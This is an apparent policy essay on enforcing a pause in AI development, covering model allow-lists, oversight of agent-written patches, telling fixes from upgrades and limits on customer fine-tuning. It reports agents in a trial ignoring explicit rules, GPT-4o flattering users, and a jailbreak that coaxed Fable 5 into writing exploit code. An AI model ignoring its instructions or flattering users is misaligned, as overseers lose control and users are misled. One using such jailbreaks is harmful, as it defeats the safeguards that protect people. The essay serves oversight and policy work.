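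This is the bluntest of the four controls. If the regulator left Astra off the list, AI researchers would lose access to it, but so would people who use it to translate contracts. The loss would be hard to limit, because a model that is good at ordinary programming will generally also be good at the engineering side of AI research.

Which models got onto the list would depend heavily on the test. A test of engineering skill would probably exclude every leading coding model. A trial like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran would have let Opus 4.8 onto the list, even though the model does useful work for researchers. The regulator would also have to test each model with the harness customers use, for the reasons given in the previous section.

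Barring only the strongest model from AI research would probably push researchers to the next strongest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those jobs were experiments on models, not research done by them, but researchers barred from using the best agent would presumably switch to the second best.

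Inspectors would also need proof of which model a chip is running. The chip would have to report the model's fingerprint accurately, and Scher expects the secrecy of current AI hardware and software to complicate this. He gives digital rights management, which is meant to stop people copying films and games, as the closest precedent, and it has a poor record. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could ignore the list. Barnett therefore thinks that even small clusters would have to be monitored if they could run a dangerous model, which might be prohibitively difficult.

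For services already in use, the best combination is probably a legal ban that applies to everyone, close inspection of the developers, and screening of the strongest models when they work as agents. A permitted list makes more sense for models not yet released when the pause begins, because nobody depends on them yet.

### Letting agents write patches

These controls also affect maintenance, because AI now writes much of the code that keeps the services running. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. A rule that barred AI agents from working on an AI company's software would force engineers to write by hand the code they had been delegating to AI.

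The 80% is a share of the code rather than of all the work, so the loss would be smaller than that figure suggests. If AI has less than doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, doing without it would slow that research by less than half. The effect on maintenance may be different, but a company could probably still keep its service running. The stronger objection to a ban is the security risk, because attackers would keep using AI to look for flaws. The Brotli case has already shown that OpenAI's agents can find serious flaws in other people's software. A pause should allow agents to write patches, provided that a person decides what each patch is for and approves it before release.

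That approval depends on human code review, which is in short supply at these companies. Review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers in a hurry may approve changes they don't fully understand, and a patch that fixes a leak could also contain a better training method. A pause should ease the pressure somewhat, because there would be less research code to review. The regulator could also cap the number of changes each reviewer may approve in a day, though any cap would be a guess at first.

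Relying on instructions alone to control the agents would be unwise. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. An agent that repairs the billing system should therefore have no access to training code, model weights or the clusters used for experiments. These restrictions will stop it if it strays from its task, even when nobody is watching.

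The amount of review should depend on what the patch changes. One engineer who did not assign the task could approve a change to ordinary server software after the usual tests. Code that trains a model, runs its harness or monitors its behaviour is more sensitive, so two people should read it, one of whom could be a resident inspector. When attackers are exploiting a flaw, one engineer could release the patch at once and a second person could review it within, say, three days. The company would keep the agent's instructions and a log of its actions with each patch.

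A second model could screen the patches for signs of forbidden research, as Scher suggests for company code in general. It should ideally come from a different developer, since a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes. The screening would help reviewers decide where to look, but an engineer should still have to sign off on each patch.

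## Separating security patches and bug fixes from upgrades

What a patch changes matters more than whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Operators use "update" for a corrected server program, a retrained safeguard classifier, a new line in the system instructions and a new set of weights, and users often can't tell which they have received. Only new weights can require training the main model, which is also how developers make models more capable. A rule that sorts fixes by what they change could therefore settle most cases without anyone judging the operator's motives.

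### Where a fix goes

Many operators run their models with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model's weights and answers requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes a serious flaw in vLLM that became public in February 2026. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing an address in the server's memory. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers have to guess where they are, and the leak cut the possibilities from about four billion to about eight. An attacker could then use a second flaw, in the video-decoding software vLLM relied on, to run code on the server.

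Red Hat, which sells products built on vLLM, rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker needed no password to exploit it, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the flaw and runs the same model weights as before.

Such patches often come bundled with other changes. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), published in June, describes another flaw in vLLM that let attackers run code on the server. Version 0.22.0 fixed it. To get the fix, an operator who had stayed on 0.14.1 since February would have had to accept all the other changes made since that version, probably including faster serving, unless somebody applied the fix to the old version.

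A safeguard classifier does need training, on examples of what to block and what to allow, but retraining it leaves the main model alone.

Developers can change a model's system instructions without training the model. On 16 April 2026, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming product, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

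Faults in the weights are harder to remove, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts. An OpenAI employee quoted in Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) said the first fix was a new system message. On 28 April OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). For a lasting fix, it planned to change both its training techniques and the model's instructions, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

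An engineer can't find the flattery in a file of weights and delete it, so an operator has three options: mask the fault with instructions, go back to an older file, or train the model further. Going back needs no training, so a pause could allow it freely as long as the older version had already been in public use. But it only fixes faults that an update introduced. Every earlier version of the chat model also invented court cases, so going back wouldn't fix that fault.

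### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest test of a classifier fix came in June 2026, when the US government forced a widely used model offline over a flaw in its safeguards. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strict classifiers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

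Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past the model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In response, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

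The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, says officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Someone familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

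On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick now required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

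Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also denied the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own risk evaluation.

Customers lost a model that had been public for three days and that Anthropic said was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Companies using Mythos to look for flaws in their software had to stop. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so switching off an operator's whole service would probably do more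 harm than this ban did.

It is doubtful that the jailbreak justified any of this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company also reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but this too is Anthropic's account.

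The company worked with the government to train an improved classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown.

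By then, Anthropic had also made several promises. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls mentions the company's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision depended on the classifier and how much on these promises.

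The fix very probably did not change the main model's weights. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) states that Anthropic introduced the classifier "instead of changing the core AI model". Anthropic's account describes only the classifier and does not explicitly say that the weights stayed the same. During a pause, a regulator should ask for an explicit statement that the weights are unchanged and check it against the model's fingerprint.

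A badly worded pause could have made this repair illegal. If a "covered system" included the classifiers around a model, a ban on modifying covered systems would forbid retraining those classifiers. The operator could then have responded to Amazon's report only by withdrawing the model or leaving the jailbreak unfixed. The definition should therefore exclude classifiers, or the statute should expressly allow work on them.

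### When a repair raises the score

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each in detail.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. On 25 August, a faulty setting began inserting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Another change that day exposed an old error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. When a model writes, the server ranks the possible next tokens and picks one. It was using a fast, approximate ranking, and the compiler error sometimes made it drop the most likely token.

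Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes. None of this involved retraining Claude, but tests before and after the fixes could still have shown a gain. Suppose a model normally scores 80, drops to 72 because of a fault and returns to 80 after the repair. A regulator who sees only the last two results will see a rise of eight points, the same as if an upgrade had taken a healthy model from 80 to 88.

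The tests would often show no loss. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture the decline its users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging may also hide a decline. In a hypothetical case where 16% of requests went to the wrong server and each of those answers scored ten points lower, the average would fall by only 1.6 points, which could easily be within the test's normal variation. A regulator who required a measured loss before allowing a repair would have blocked repairs that thousands of users could see were necessary.

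Anthropic's last repair also did more than restore the old state. It replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one and made some of the arithmetic more precise, which slightly reduced efficiency. Claude might therefore have ended up slightly better than it was before the problems began. A rule on repairs should allow small improvements like this, since few engineers would restore a method they knew to be faulty.

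The capability baseline could itself contain a fault. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the product seemed frozen. Other users complained that the model had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. If a pause had begun on 1 April, the reversal would have looked like a forbidden gain, although it only restored the default that was in place on 1 March.

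Operators should therefore keep the versions they served in the months before the pause, so that an inspector can test an older one when an operator claims to be restoring lost performance. The claim should also name the change that caused the loss and the date it went live, as Anthropic was able to do in 2025. The Wisconsin utility used this kind of evidence to get two of its baselines corrected, and it is hard to invent afterwards if the inspector has the old code.

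It is simpler to prove that a rollback like GPT-4o's involved no new training. If OpenAI had reloaded the previous week's weights, the file's fingerprint would match one already in the register. A flattery test couldn't confirm this, because the model's score would improve whether OpenAI had reloaded old weights or trained new ones.

### A minor version with a major gain

In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-0528, a new version of its reasoning model. It called the release a "minor version upgrade", according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google*. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70% to 87.5%, more than halving its error rate. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.3%.

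VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that DeepSeek attributed the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training. The new version also reasoned for longer, averaging 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000. Part of the gain may come from this longer reasoning, but the published figures don't show how much.

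According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), the same release invented fewer facts and was better at function calling, in which a model triggers an action in other software. Either change could pass for a bug fix on its own, but when both come in the same file as an improvement in mathematics, a regulator has to accept or refuse the whole file. Newer models have far surpassed these scores, but operators still release repairs and upgrades together. Cursor's much smaller updates to its coding model, sometimes only five hours apart, raise the same difficulty.

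A similar case from 2026 involved Fable 5's classifier, which at launch blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update to reduce false alarms, for which it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

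As with DeepSeek, an update announced as routine let users do noticeably more. Anthropic retrained a classifier, as in the June repair, but this time to let more requests through. Most of the users wanted help with things like lab results and school biology, and the new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. But Anthropic believes Fable 5 could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, so a mistake in what the new classifier allows could be serious.

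A maintenance exemption should therefore let operators tighten a classifier immediately and report the change afterwards. Before loosening one, an operator should have to show which requests would no longer be blocked and how the model handles them.

### Three borderline fixes

**Training against jailbreaks.** Operators can block a jailbreak with a classifier, as Anthropic did in June, or train the main model to refuse. Because this training is meant to reduce what users can get from the model, it is the most sympathetic case for changing weights during a pause. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, so permission to train against each new jailbreak would amount to permission to train indefinitely. Material unrelated to jailbreaks could easily get into so many training runs.

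A severity scale could limit such training to serious cases. In its notes on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic proposes a draft scale from 0 to 4, based on:

- how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily somebody could find it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. The Amazon technique would probably score at or near 0 on Anthropic's account of it, although Anthropic would then be scoring a jailbreak of its own model. During a pause, an outside body should score jailbreaks, and the operator should train the weights only if a jailbreak is severe and a classifier has failed to stop it. The training data should be attacks and refusals, with ordinary requests included only to keep the model from refusing too much.

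**Correcting faulty tool use.** An agent may pick the wrong tool because of a bug in its harness, the software that runs the model, rather than a problem with its weights. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude gradually lost its record of why it had chosen each step, and users complained of forgetfulness and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the code on 10 April.

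If the company had instead trained the model to choose tools well despite the missing reasoning, the complaints might have stopped. When somebody later found and fixed the bug, the model would have been better than it had ever been. An operator should have to rule out faults in the harness and the server before changing the weights.

A small improvement in tool use can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If each tool call has a 2% chance of failing and one failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 50-call task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a fix cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, the probability rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. Real agents often recover from errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. But a fix that barely changes the success rate of each call could still double the number of long tasks an agent finishes, including tasks in AI research, so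 the regulator should test the fix on whole tasks before allowing it.

**Improving secure coding.** A model that writes programs with security holes is doing its job badly. Anthropic's notes class secure coding as a benign use, but class finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss as high-risk. The two skills overlap, since a model that can avoid a subtle flaw in its own code is likely to recognise one in somebody else's. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak took the form of a request to fix code.

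Training a model to write secure code should count as an upgrade, because it would probably make the model a better programmer in general and there is usually no lost performance to restore. The operator can get part of the benefit without changing the weights, by having the harness run a security scanner over the code before the user receives it or by adding an instruction to avoid certain unsafe functions. Those changes would still need the usual check on the harness.

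### Refusing a patch and allowing one

The balance of risk varies by type of fix, so a single standard for all patches would be too strict for servers or too lax for weights. The table's entries are inferences from the cases above.

| Fix | Risk of refusing it | Risk of allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Attackers can take over the machine and perhaps copy the weights | The new version may also serve the model faster |
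| Stricter classifier | A known jailbreak stays open, or the operator withdraws the model | The operator blocks more harmless requests |
| Looser classifier | Users keep losing answers to harmless questions | Users reach abilities that the operator had withheld |
| System instructions | A simple fault stays in service for no good reason | New instructions may make an agent work better |
| Return to older weights | Users keep a version that the operator knows is worse | Little, if the file matches a registered fingerprint |
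| New weights | Faults as old as the model remain | A general upgrade may arrive under the name of a repair |

Leaving a server unpatched becomes more dangerous once the fix is published. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch. After vLLM's developers released version 0.14.1, anyone could compare it with the previous version and see what had been wrong. Waiting even a few weeks for a regulator would leave operators exposed to a documented attack, which is a strong argument for letting them install such patches first and report them later.

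Refusing new weights does a different sort of harm. A model that invents court cases would continue to mislead lawyers, but the fault would not get worse just because the pause lasted longer, and the operator could add a warning or a search tool that checks citations. Some faults would be bad enough to justify an exception, for instance if a model encouraged suicidal users and neither instructions nor a classifier could stop it. For most others, the chance that new weights might also make the model more capable is a good reason to wait. People who rely on the model every day will reasonably resent waiting, and the refusal would be hard to defend if the pause lasted ten years.

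### What European law requires

Two European laws affect whether an operator may leave a fault unfixed. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers hardware and software products sold in the European Union. It requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", including through security updates, for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty to fix vulnerabilities applies from December 2027.

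The Act would clearly cover a company that sells an inference server as a product. It is less certain to cover a chatbot. A downloaded app counts as a product, and so does remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the app needs to work, which could include the chatbot's servers. A service that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A lawyer could argue that this includes some jailbreaks, but that argument is untested.

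The AI Act imposes more general duties. Providers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and must protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. A provider would struggle to meet that last duty while running a server with a published flaw rated 9.8. Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring must also resist attempts to manipulate them, and a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply.

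Neither law is likely to force an operator to retrain a model to remove a fault. The AI Act mostly leaves the choice of remedy to the provider, who can often use a classifier or withdraw the system instead. But a conflict could arise over server patches. If an American pause forbade every change to a covered system, and defined the system to include its serving software, a company selling in Europe might have to break one law to obey the other, or leave the European market.

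The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to provide new security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, where technically feasible. The rules of a pause could include the same requirement. For vLLM, this would mean releasing the February version with only the June fix added. Separating fixes is much harder for weights, but the operator could at least train only on examples of the fault and release the result without other changes. A test of the new version would then measure the effect of that one repair.

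## Deciding which customer fine-tuning may continue

A customer's fine-tuning job usually affects only that customer, while retraining the operator's main model affects every user, so a single job does less to weaken a pause than a new release would. But there are thousands of these jobs, customers choose the training material, and the operator may never examine the resulting models closely.

### What the customer does

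Suppose a hospital wants a model that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a cloud service where the hospital would pick an open-weight base model from a library, upload its examples, accept or change some suggested settings and submit the job. The training runs on the provider's chips and restarts automatically if hardware fails. The hospital then gets a private version of the model, which it can run through the provider or download and run anywhere. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can normally use their private version but not download it.

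There are three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the hospital supplies transcripts paired with good notes, and training makes the model more likely to write similar notes. In preference tuning, the hospital supplies two notes for each transcript and marks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the better note relative to the worse one, usually with a limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point.

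Reinforcement fine-tuning is reinforcement learning on the customer's own tasks, with a scoring rule in place of example answers. The customer can write the rule as a short program or have another model score the answers, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The customer can also use logs of its earlier requests instead of uploading data. Computer Weekly's *AWS simplifies model customisation* reports that AWS promised customers would not need a PhD in machine learning to do this.

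Snowflake's *Cortex Training* uses a customer service agent to illustrate the difference between supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. Supervised examples teach the agent how the company diagnoses problems and when it escalates them. With reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trying things and seeing results such as cost and whether the problem was solved, so it may find a shorter way to solve a problem than any employee had shown it. Reinforcement fine-tuning deserves more suspicion during a pause because a good scoring rule can reward solutions that nobody supplied, while supervised training mostly spreads skill that somebody already had.

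The provider can fine-tune a model by changing all its weights, or by freezing them and training a small add-on called an adapter. The usual type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then runs with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Training still runs the whole model on every example, so LoRA reduces computation by much less than it reduces the number of trained weights.

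The fingerprint check suggested earlier for frozen models would miss an adapter. The base file is unchanged, so its fingerprint still matches the register even though the customer is using a model that behaves differently. An inspector would need to register the adapter too, or at least confirm that none is loaded.

With an adapter-only rule, the operator could remove an adapter in seconds and return the customer to the registered model. The rule would also limit the gain from fine-tuning. Snowflake says that training every weight costs more but can improve accuracy further on demanding tasks. Treating adapters as harmless would still be a mistake, because Snowflake also sells them for reinforcement learning.

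### What customers can buy in late 2026

| Service | What a customer can tune | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-serve | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Examples or a scoring rule; closing to everyone in January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI models, including GPT-4o for current customers and GPT-5 for approved ones | Examples or a scoring rule |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash and some open-weight models | Examples; repeated rounds of tuning |
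| Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker | Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and many open-weight models | Examples, preferences or a scoring rule |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova models at several stages of their original training | Data mixed with Amazon's own; a scoring rule |
| Tinker | Open-weight models of up to a trillion weights | The training procedure itself |
| Snowflake Cortex Training (preview) | Open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM | The training procedure; an adapter or all the weights |
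| Crusoe | Open-weight models | Examples and settings; the finished file |

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model for 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start jobs from 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which it has scheduled for 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who trained a version of GPT-4.1 just before the cutoff could therefore use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agreed to sell them dedicated capacity.

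Tuned versions of o4-mini were due to be shut down earlier, on 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, and asked whether the money already spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

Microsoft still sells some of the fine-tuning services that OpenAI is withdrawing. In February it extended training on GPT-4o for current customers, hundreds of whom had put trillions of tokens through their tuned versions (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In May it added reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, with access by approval. A pause rule should therefore cover every company that hosts a model. If it bound only the developer, customers could still fine-tune the model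 through another host.

Customers mostly cannot fine-tune the strongest closed models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 20 November 2026, but they include no tuning among the dozens of features listed for the Gemini 4 models released that month. Anthropic's fine-tuning offer was always narrow. In November 2024, Amazon Bedrock was the only managed service that could fine-tune a Claude model, and it supported only Claude 3 Haiku, the most compact one, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

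Customers can fine-tune a growing number of open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists models from gpt-oss-120b down to one with about 1.5 billion weights. Five of the twelve are models like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning another company's model on the output of its own reasoning model. A customer who fine-tunes one of these adds a third layer of training by a third company. A register of deployed models would have to record where each layer came from.

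Two of the services in the table go well beyond adaptation. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* says customers can "build their own frontier models", starting from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Amazon offers checkpoints from before, during and after the later stages of training, and customers can mix their data with Amazon's at each stage. A customer who starts from an early checkpoint does part of the work that made Nova a finished product. Forge also gives customers some new models before their wide release, so drafters would have to decide whether a model available only to Forge subscribers counts as deployed. The service may be becoming less important in practice, since eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reported in July that Amazon was scaling back several Nova models, including one it had promised Forge customers early access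 to.

Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines, gives customers control of the training procedure. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it opened to everyone on 12 December 2025, and Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced that customers could now tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The customer writes an ordinary program that calls a few basic operations, which run on the company's chips. According to VentureBeat, one operation, forward_backward, computes how the weights should change, and another, sample, generates text. A customer can combine these operations into a standard supervised job or a new form of reinforcement learning.

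The second possibility is research into training methods, which most pause proposals are meant to stop. Such research is also part of Tinker's appeal. The newsletter article *Fine-Tuning Simplified* predicts that Tinker will be most useful to academics, start-ups and mid-size companies that want to do more AI research or development.

### How much fine-tuning adds

Vendors' figures are not much help here. AWS has claimed that reinforcement fine-tuning can raise accuracy by 66% over the base model, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds doubles down on customizing, fine tuning AI models, agents*. Early testers of OpenAI's version reported a 40% improvement (Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*). If AWS's figure is relative, a rise from 30% to 50% correct would match it. Both claims come from people selling or trying out the method, and concern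 tasks chosen because the method suits them. They are fair evidence that fine-tuning can make a model much better at the task it was tuned for, but almost no evidence about the model's other abilities.

The more useful evidence comes from developers' own post-training, such as DeepSeek's "minor" update of R1, which produced a large gain in mathematics. That was a general programme by a leading laboratory. A hospital's fine-tuning job would be nothing like it, but customers can now pay to use similar methods.

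Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or makes it use existing ones more reliably. For example, suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 2% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it would solve the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, someone could argue that the model already had the skill, and that anyone able to check the answers and pay for 100 attempts might already have had most of the benefit.

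Fine-tuning that turns a model's rare successes into common ones matters during a pause because it makes the model more useful for AI research, even if it adds no strictly new ability. Repeated attempts often can't replace this training, because many tasks have no easy way to check an answer, and an agent that has to take fifty steps in a row cannot try each one a hundred times. But if a model never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to build on, and the customer has to supply worked examples or an easier version first.

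Whether narrow training improves general ability depends a good deal on the task. Learning one insurer's claim categories is unlikely to improve a model at anything else, and may do harm. AWS warns that when organisations continue training a model on only their own data, it often suffers "catastrophic forgetting", losing basic abilities as it learns the new material. Forge counters this by mixing in training data that Amazon has curated. That is sensible engineering, but forgetting also makes it harder to turn a customer's model into a better general one, and the added data removes that obstacle. During a pause, a provider could reasonably withdraw its general-purpose training data while leaving customers free to use their own.

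Customer fine-tuning is most worrying when it trains models to program, because so much of AI research is programming. Snowflake's named customers include OpenHands, which often uses reinforcement learning to train models for coding tasks, and ResolveAI, whose agents find and repair faults in running software. ResolveAI's research lead says that the company trains on long tasks and that its jobs use from several hundred to more than 1,000 chips. If those were H100s, 1,000 of them would reach the MIRI draft's threshold for approval in about three hours. A customer may therefore itself be a serious AI laboratory, training a model to carry out long engineering tasks without help.

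Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally. If an operator relies on refusals to keep a model from doing AI research, a customer with a few hundred examples might remove that safeguard without teaching the model anything new. The operator should therefore screen the tuned model's requests and actions in the same way as the original's, whatever the adapter was for.

### Allowing everything or stopping everything

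Companies that sell fine-tuning advertise the control customers can have over their models. Erwan Menard of Crusoe praises open models for "giving you full control of their lifecycle", and Snowflake says enterprises want self-determination over their AI. Neither discusses a pause, but customer control is a reasonable argument for letting fine-tuning continue during one. A hospital that has paid to adapt a model to its own records depends on that version, and may need to update it as its forms, drugs and staff change every year.

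A stronger argument for keeping managed fine-tuning services open is that closing them would make enforcement harder. Anyone with the weights of an open model and a few chips can fine-tune it in private. If a pause closed the managed services, honest customers such as hospitals would stop fine-tuning, and the people a regulator cares about would move to machines that nobody is watching. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues for a long halt leaves small jobs alone.

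The reported House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead stop all fine-tuning of covered systems. Its sponsors have not published a detailed defence of that clause, but it could be defended on several grounds. A complete ban would spare the regulator from guessing what customers intend, prevent a long series of permitted jobs from adding up to a better model, and stop customers from using fine-tuning to get around a model's refusals. It would not necessarily do businesses serious harm. OpenAI's customers already face losing self-serve fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to a pause, and they can use longer instructions or have the model look up relevant documents before answering. Snowflake itself recommends looking up documents when the information changes often.

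Supporters of the ban may not have noticed that it would leave some customers without a working tuned model. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so when the operator retires that model, the customer has to train again. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares this to keeping a private copy of somebody else's software and redoing the changes with every release. In the Google forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer whose live service ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro faced a shutdown in June 2026 with no newer Gemini to tune. A pause that forbade fine-tuning but let operators retire old models would put many more customers in that position. The pause should either require operators to keep serving the models that customers have tuned, or let customers fine-tune another deployed model on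 the same examples.

A complete ban on customer fine-tuning seems too broad for supervised jobs on narrow tasks, which are clearly useful and probably add almost nothing to a model's general ability. Unrestricted fine-tuning is just as hard to defend when services let customers invent training methods on a trillion-weight model. The difficulty is writing a rule that separates these two kinds of work.

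### Five ways to draw the line

Three customers show where each rule works. The first is the hospital, which has 5,000 consultations and notes that doctors have corrected. The second is a firm that sells accounting software and wants to train an agent to fix bugs in it, using reinforcement learning that scores the agent on whether the program passes its tests. The third is an AI developer that fine-tunes its own deployed model for its own staff and calls itself a customer. The entries are inferences from how the methods and services work.

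| Rule | Hospital's notes | Accounting firm's coding agent | AI developer as its own customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose | Allowed | Allowed, although the model may also get better at AI research | Forbidden if the aim is a better general model, which the developer can deny |
| By method: no reinforcement learning | Allowed | Stopped in its present form | Stopped, but the developer knows how to imitate it |
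| By data: the customer's own records | Allowed | Allowed, although the records are code | Allowed, which is a serious flaw |
| By customer | Allowed | Allowed unless the firm also builds general models | Forbidden |
| By size | Allowed | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |

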